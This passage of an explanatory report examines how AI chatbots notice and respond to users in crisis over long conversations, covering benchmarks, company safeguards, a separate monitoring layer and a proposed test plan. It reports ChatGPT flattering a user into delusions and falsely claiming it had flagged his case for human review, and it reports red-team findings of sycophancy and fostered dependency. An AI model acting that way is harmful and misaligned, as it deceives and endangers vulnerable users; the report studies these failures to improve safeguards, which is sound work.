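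The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4 per cent of the weighted requirements, and the median model met 71.4 per cent. Models rarely wrote anything harmful or preachy, but they did much worse at calming the situation, where the median was 46 per cent.

The researchers then took the conversations in which a model had met every requirement for recognising the crisis, and counted those in which it missed at least one requirement for directing the user to help:

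12,824 / 36,337 = 35.3 per cent.

If a model tells Ruth that she sounds hopeless and may be in danger, but suggests only a breathing exercise, the failure is in state use. The model estimated her condition correctly but didn't act on that estimate, so a better memory or another summary of her messages would not fix the problem.

The 35.3 per cent covers much milder failures than this one. The researchers examined a random 200 of the conversations in the gap and found that 94.5 per cent offered some route to human help, and 77 per cent named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5 per cent offered no route at all. Applied to the whole gap, that is

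0.353 × 0.055 ≈ 2 per cent

of the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis. In most of the rest, the advice was generic or lacked a particular service or safety step. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources, which is broader than this breakdown supports.

The scoring rule also adds to the gap. In 21 per cent of the gap conversations with several user messages, the model had earlier offered a way to get help but didn't repeat it in its last reply. That may be a real lapse if the danger has grown since, but the user still has any phone number the model gave earlier.

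To find out why models leave things out, Rein and colleagues showed 22 models pairs of replies, one of the model's own that had missed a requirement and one that met it. For 85 per cent of the weight lost to missed requirements, the model could pick the reply that met the requirement after reading the requirement, but did not otherwise think that reply was the better one to send. For only 4.1 per cent, the model could not tell the two replies apart. When the missing item was a source of help, the models argued in 39.4 per cent of their explanations that leaving it out was right.

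So most of the omissions don't come from inability. Some may be errors in estimating the user's state rather than failures to act on it. For example, a model may recognise the distress but leave out a crisis line because it underestimates the danger. Clinicians agreed less about whether a reply had recognised the crisis than about any other dimension, so passing that part of the test is weak evidence that the model judged the severity correctly.

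Models scored 68.5 per cent in conversations with several user messages and 74.2 per cent in those with one. The longer conversations may be harder and have more demanding requirements, so this gap does not show that models get worse over turns. The user's messages in the main test are also fixed, so a bad reply cannot make the user more desperate.

In a separate set of 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, trained testers tried to provoke violations from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Eighteen of the conversations contained a violation. The most common type was flattering or uncritical engagement, which appeared in 15 conversations, and emotional dependency appeared in 10. The labels apply to whole conversations, so they don't show when the violations began.

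### A million words with one user

Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT in May 2025 was far longer than any of these, running to more than a million words and 300 hours, according to Fortune (2025). Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, grew increasingly paranoid over about three weeks. At a typical 0.75 words per token, a million words is about 1.3 million tokens, which is roughly thirty times the length of the friends' chat and too long to fit in a million-token context window.

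Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) describes how ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. It urged him to report the weaknesses to government agencies. Adler also ran automatic classifiers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab on a sample of 200 messages. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90 per cent affirmed that he was unique.

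ChatGPT kept giving comforting answers after Brooks had realised what was happening. When he wanted to report the conversation to OpenAI, ChatGPT treated the situation as an emergency and told him that it had flagged the case for human review. It repeated this when he checked a few hours later, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no ability to do so.

Brooks finally broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini may have answered differently because it had no weeks of its own agreement to contradict. Brooks may also have already had doubts by the time he asked it. The transcripts of one case are not enough to separate these explanations.

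The Brooks case can't tell us how often such spirals happen, because it became known for going so badly. The classifier figures lack a comparison with ordinary conversations, in which ChatGPT may also have agreed with users most of the time. A single percentage for the sample also doesn't show whether the agreement grew over the weeks. And we can't know what Brooks would have believed if the chatbot had been more sceptical.

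There are other users like him. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 real-world reports, and its researchers judged that delusions were present in 102 of them. Some of these reports are second-hand, and people who were not harmed have little reason to submit one, so the share does not show how common delusions are among chatbot users in general.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real transcripts, using 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Each model read a conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. Every model's replies showed less delusional, flattering and harm-enabling behaviour than the original ones. This was true even of GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, so part of the difference comes from selecting conversations that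 went badly. The original app may also have used instructions or memories that the test lacks.

When GPT-5.4 received more of the earlier conversation, its replies were more often delusional and less often discouraged violence. This supports the idea that a long history can itself lead a model to endorse a user's beliefs, which the Brooks case could only suggest. However, the histories contain at most 20 messages, a tiny part of a conversation like his. Because the next user message always comes from the original transcript, the test also cannot show whether a better reply would have changed what the person wrote next.

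## Building systems that must notice slow escalation

Suppose Ruth writes to the assistant in their private chat for several weeks. At message 40 she says she can't see the point of planning anything for next year, and at message 180 she says her friends would get on better without her. At message 260 she asks for help with a goodbye message to the group. That request would be ordinary from someone changing jobs, but it is alarming after Ruth's two earlier remarks. A system can recognize the danger only if it still has both remarks and considers them together with the request.

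A warning sign has to get through five steps before it does any good, and each step has its own errors.

| Step | What the system should do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice message 40 | It takes the remark for tiredness, or flags every gloomy sentence |
| Keep | Store what Ruth wrote and when | A summary drops the remark, or turns it into "user is suicidal" |
| Combine | Read messages 40, 180 and 260 together | It judges each one separately, or counts one bad evening as five signs |
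| Act | Ask Ruth if she is safe, offer a crisis line or involve a person | It writes a touching goodbye message, or calls for an ambulance too soon |
| Withdraw | Ease off once she has found help and is clearly better | It treats her as fragile for months, or relaxes as soon as she changes the subject |

If each of the first four steps works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four work in 0.9⁴ = 66 per cent of cases. Perfecting the fourth step, the reply, would raise this only to 73 per cent. A test that scores only the last reply cannot show which step needs repair.

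### How OpenAI's safeguards changed

The best-documented attempt to fix this is OpenAI's. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also reported that its classifiers had underestimated the severity of some content and let it through. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, it announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models.

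The first results for long conversations appeared that October in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI built a set of long conversations from real-world scenarios, choosing those most likely to make a model fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable in them. The post doesn't define "long", so the figure is hard to apply to a chat of 300 messages.

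OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the percentage of the default model's replies that did not break the company's rules before and after the October update.

| Type of conversation | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3 | 92.6 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7 | 97.6 |
| Intent to self-harm | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 |

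The gains in the first two rows probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which lowers the older model's score.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), such test conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain bad replies from past models. They therefore measure whether a model can recover from those replies, but are a poor measure of whether it would have given similar ones itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests added that year in which a simulated user reacts to the model. These tests score every reply, not only the last.

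### What a safety summary is

Ruth might also write each of her three messages in a separate chat, in which case no single transcript would contain the pattern. For such cases, OpenAI introduced *safety summaries*, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI distinguishes them from ChatGPT's general memory of a user's tastes and circumstances. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a note, how much earlier conversation it should cover and how long it should stay relevant. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to act on this context by calming the situation, withholding dangerous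 details or suggesting something safer.

For Ruth, a good note might read, "Wrote on 3 May that she sees no point in planning for next year; wrote on 19 May that her friends would do better without her." A note like this addresses the second and third steps in the table, but not the first.

OpenAI reports these improvements in safe responses on deliberately hard tests:

| Setting | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
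|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The first row probably owes more to training than to the notes, whose purpose is to carry information from one conversation to another.

OpenAI doesn't give the rates before the change, and without them the percentages could mean very different things. Suppose 60 per cent of responses were safe at first. If "improved by 50%" means half as many safe responses again, the new rate is 60 × 1.5 = 90 per cent. If it means that unsafe responses fell by half, the new rate is 80 per cent. On the first reading, which fits the wording better, the old rate cannot have been above

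100 / 1.5 ≈ 67 per cent,

because the new one would otherwise exceed 100. At least a third of the responses in that test would then have been unsafe before the update. The matching limit for the 16 per cent gain is 86 per cent. So the smaller gain may belong to the category where ChatGPT was already safer, and nobody outside the company can determine which category is safer now. The number of turns and the number of test conversations are missing too.

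Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. If the scale starts at 1, the factuality average could mean that a third of the notes were perfect and the rest slightly off, or that five in six were perfect and one in six got the lowest score. The latter case would be much worse, since a false note that someone has threatened a relative could affect every later conversation. The scores also don't cover conversations that should have produced a note but didn't.

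In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the notes, which is reassuring about everyday use. But few users would ever have a false note written about them, so even serious harm to those few would barely change the average across all users.

### Newer scores, and why they don't line up

In August 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models and repeated the tests with a reactive simulated user. The table combines the self-harm results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) with those the company published in May. Each score is the share of replies that broke no rule.

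| Model | Published in May | Published in August |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.924 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.913 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 0.901 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 0.911 |

In the August column, the June update brought a large improvement, but GPT-5.6 Sol then lost more than half of it. OpenAI calls that drop statistically significant, although it saw no increase in bad responses when it tested the model with real users. Dangerous conversations are so rare that such a test can easily miss a change of this size.

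The first two rows show why scores from different months should be compared with caution. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 11 points lower in August than in May, and the order of the two models reversed. OpenAI cautions that its datasets, rules and graders change over time, and that figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models. Evidence that safeguards are improving therefore has to come from testing old and new models in the same run of the same test.

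Counting replies also hides how failures cluster, which matters when a user is in danger. A score of 0.90 could mean one bad reply in every ten-reply conversation, or nine faultless conversations and one that is bad throughout.

### What Anthropic and Google publish

An Anthropic post on users' well-being reports the percentage of appropriate responses in three kinds of test on suicide and self-harm. None of the tests included the standing instructions that Anthropic's own app gives the model.

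| Model | Single message with clear risk | Simulated conversation | Real conversation that had already gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |

The three models look equally safe on single messages but differ by up to 55 points in conversations, so single-message scores alone wouldn't help a buyer choose between them. Length doesn't fully explain the lower conversation scores, because the conversation test also checks whether the model asks clarifying questions and offers help without being overbearing.

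For the third column, Anthropic took conversations that users had shared as feedback, in which older Claude models had sometimes responded badly, and had the newer model continue from the middle. The newer model treats the old replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. In a similar test on flattery, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes the difference to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. Still, Opus 4.5 recovered best when the danger was suicide and worst when the problem was flattery, as it was in Allan Brooks's conversation.

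These models are all about a year old. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes conversations in which Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user, following an expert's script. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. This is stricter than counting individual replies, so the two companies' percentages are not comparable. The card also compares the model alone with the model in Anthropic's app, where it receives the company's standing instructions. On single harmful requests of all kinds, these instructions raised the share of harmless replies from 94.67 to 99.53 per cent, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 0 to 0.34 per cent.

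Standing instructions can correct a model's behavior with little effort. When Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, Anthropic largely dealt with it by changing the app's instructions. A company that builds its own service directly on the model doesn't get this fix unless it writes similar instructions.

Google's public account mainly covers what the user sees. Its *An update on our mental health work* describes a panel that connects users to a crisis line by chat with a single touch when a conversation points to suicide or self-harm. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards* reports that the option, once active, stays visible for the rest of the conversation. This is a very simple way to keep a warning, because the software doesn't have to keep a record of why the panel appeared or determine when to remove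 it. A button that stays too long also does little harm.

An outside test partly supports the developers. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that rates media for families, found that Claude kept offering crisis help when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. The organisation still advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because it believes a general assistant cannot reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere. Explicit signs of a crisis are easier to handle, as they were for most models in the scenarios with the child and her puppy.

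### A separate layer that watches the conversation

Instead of improving the chatbot, a developer can have other software watch it. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested such a layer. Nearly all of them work for Sword Health, the company that built it. The layer has three parts:

1. A small classifier with 4 billion parameters reads each new user message along with the whole conversation so far. Its makers tuned it to miss as little as possible, so it raises many alarms.
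2. A second model, GPT-5-chat, checks each alarm. It dismisses figures of speech, past events with no sign of current danger and academic discussion.
3. If the alarm stands, the software adds instructions to the chatbot's input, such as to acknowledge what the user wrote, voice concern and offer a crisis line. It also records that an alarm is active, so the guidance persists without the chatbot starting the whole routine again at every turn.

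On one set of single messages, the second check cut false alarms from 10.0 to 1.6 per cent, while the share of real risks caught fell only from 88.8 to 87.7 per cent.

The main test used 662 simulated conversations, 400 of them with the layer switched on. GPT-5-chat or Qwen3.5-27B played the chatbot, and another model played people based on real accounts of distress. Five psychologists labelled the conversations. When switched on, the layer raised an alarm in 92 per cent of conversations with a risk and 15 per cent of those without. This false-alarm rate is far above the 1.6 per cent for single messages, perhaps because a conversation gives more chances for a mistake. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If risk were that rare among conversations and the error rates stayed the same, only about 1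 alarm in 100 would be correct.

In these figures, a single alarm anywhere in a conversation counts as success. The layer caught only 57 per cent of individual risky messages. This is less bad than it looks, because an alarm stays active once raised and because a message counted as risky if even one psychologist marked it. The first alarm came an average of 1.9 turns after a psychologist first marked a message, though the typical conversation had no delay.

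The psychologists then judged how the chatbot had responded to the risk. These are estimated percentages of responses:

| Judgement | GPT-5-chat alone | GPT-5-chat with the layer | Qwen alone | Qwen with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right amount of escalation | 62.9 | 88.5 | 28.3 | 87.5 |
| Too little | 31.5 | 6.2 | 63.9 | 4.3 |
| None at all | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Too much | 3.9 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 8.1 |

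Here "escalation" means raising the level of help. The layer nearly eliminated weak responses, and the rise in excessive ones is too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen may have improved partly because a different model, GPT-5-chat, checked its alarms, but that cannot explain why GPT-5-chat improved too. GPT-5-chat seems to have needed a separate check and explicit instructions more than a better understanding of the user. This fits Rein and colleagues' finding that models often recognise a crisis and then leave out help.

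The two versions of each conversation were identical up to the first confirmed alarm, so comparing them shows only what the layer adds after it finds a risk. The risks it missed count against it only in the detection figures. Areias and colleagues also found no decline with length, but this is weak evidence about slow escalation because the conversations averaged 14 turns and only 47 of the 400 had 19 or more. The researchers discarded any conversation that did not end by itself within 50 turns, so the test left out any dangers that take longer to emerge.

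### Three designs and their costs

| Design | Strength | Typical error | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, with the transcript | Has the user's exact words and can reread them | Doesn't connect distant signs, or goes along with its own earlier replies | Stores nothing new |
| The model with a maintained record | Carries signs from one conversation to the next | Repeats a false or outdated note | Keeps a file on someone's worst moments |
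| A separate classifier with human review | Does not have to please the user | Raises far more alarms than there are dangers | Lets a stranger read the conversation |

The second and third designs can be combined with the first, and a service whose users return for months probably needs all three. The harder choice is what each alarm should trigger. Let *p* be the estimated probability of danger, M the cost of doing nothing when the danger is real and F the cost of acting when it isn't. Acting is worthwhile if p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means

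p > F / (F + M).

A service should set a separate threshold for each response, based on how bad a needless response would be compared with a missed danger. If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as showing a needless crisis line, the service should show the line whenever the probability of danger is above 1 per cent. If sending the police to someone's door needlessly is a quarter as bad as missing a danger, the threshold for sending them is 20 per cent. As long as its probabilities are roughly right, the service can ask a gentle question on weak evidence and save drastic steps for strong evidence.

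People disagree about how serious these harms are, and developers rarely publish their own assumptions. Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* quotes the bioethicist Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who asks who decides that a crisis has occurred, and how. Under OpenAI's policy in August 2025, when a user seemed to be planning to hurt others, the company sent the conversation to a small team that could ban the account and refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

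Human review also gets harder as conversations get longer. A 45,000-token transcript like the friends' chat has about 34,000 words and takes more than two hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reviewers with a queue of alarms will read an extract or a summary instead. That extract or summary can omit message 40, just as a memory system can, so reviewers should at least be able to open the original messages behind each claim.

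Records, unlike transcripts, can last too long. A note about Ruth's despair could lead the assistant to give her a crisis line when she asks about train times, long after she has recovered. In Zhu and Yuan's tests, models that received an outdated reminder mostly followed it. An expiry date limits this problem and reduces how much private information a leak could expose. But the passage of time isn't evidence that Ruth is better, since she may be silent for a month because she is worse. One cheerful message doesn't show recovery either. A note should therefore include the date and the user's own words, and later notes should add signs of improvement without erasing earlier notes, so that the model can weigh both.

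### A test plan for conversations of hundreds of turns

No published test described here would show whether a service can notice Ruth's three messages. The following plan would come closer. It assumes the developer tests the whole product, with its notes, summaries and classifiers switched on, because testing the model alone leaves out most of the steps where a sign can get lost.

1. *Use real lengths.* Take the number of messages and the gaps between sessions from the service's own records, including its longest-running users. Run the same warning signs in versions of 20, 100 and 300 messages. The added material should be ordinary conversation with competing topics and moods, since empty confirmations are too easy to ignore.
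2. *Make the onset gradual.* Spread the signs so that no single message would justify an alarm. In some conversations, let the user react to the assistant. In others, keep the user's messages fixed, so that differences between systems are easier to interpret. Let every conversation run to its planned end, even after a bad reply.
3. *Include recovery.* Some users should find help and improve. Others should only change the subject, or claim to be fine while the signs continue. Record how many messages the system takes to relax in the first case, and whether it relaxes in the second.
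4. *Add harmless look-alikes.* Write pairs of conversations with identical last ten messages and different beginnings. In one, Ruth has written messages 40 and 180. In the other, she is moving abroad for work and wants to leave the group politely. A system that treats both requests for a goodbye message alike is not using the history.
5. *Score noticing and acting separately.* At several points, ask the system in a copy of the conversation, as in StateTrack-Bench, how the user is doing and which messages support its answer. Clinicians should write the requirements for a good reply in advance and mark a range of messages within which an alarm would be timely. In Areias and colleagues' much shorter conversations, psychologists who disagreed about when a risk first appeared were already about two turns apart on average.

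The two scores together point to the repair:

| | Suitable reply | Unsuitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the danger | Success | Change the model's instructions or training |
| Did not notice it | Possibly luck, or a habit of caution | Repair detection or the record |

In the last case, the testers can rerun the conversation with a correct note added by hand to see whether the model would have used the information. IntentFlux did something similar by supplying the true state.

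The number of test conversations matters as much as their design. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Three hundred dangerous conversations without a miss would therefore show that the system misses at most about 1 per cent of such cases. To show that it raises false alarms in fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, testers need about 3,000 harmless conversations without an alarm. Most of these should be everyday chats rather than look-alikes, because everyday chats will produce most of the false alarms once the service is running.
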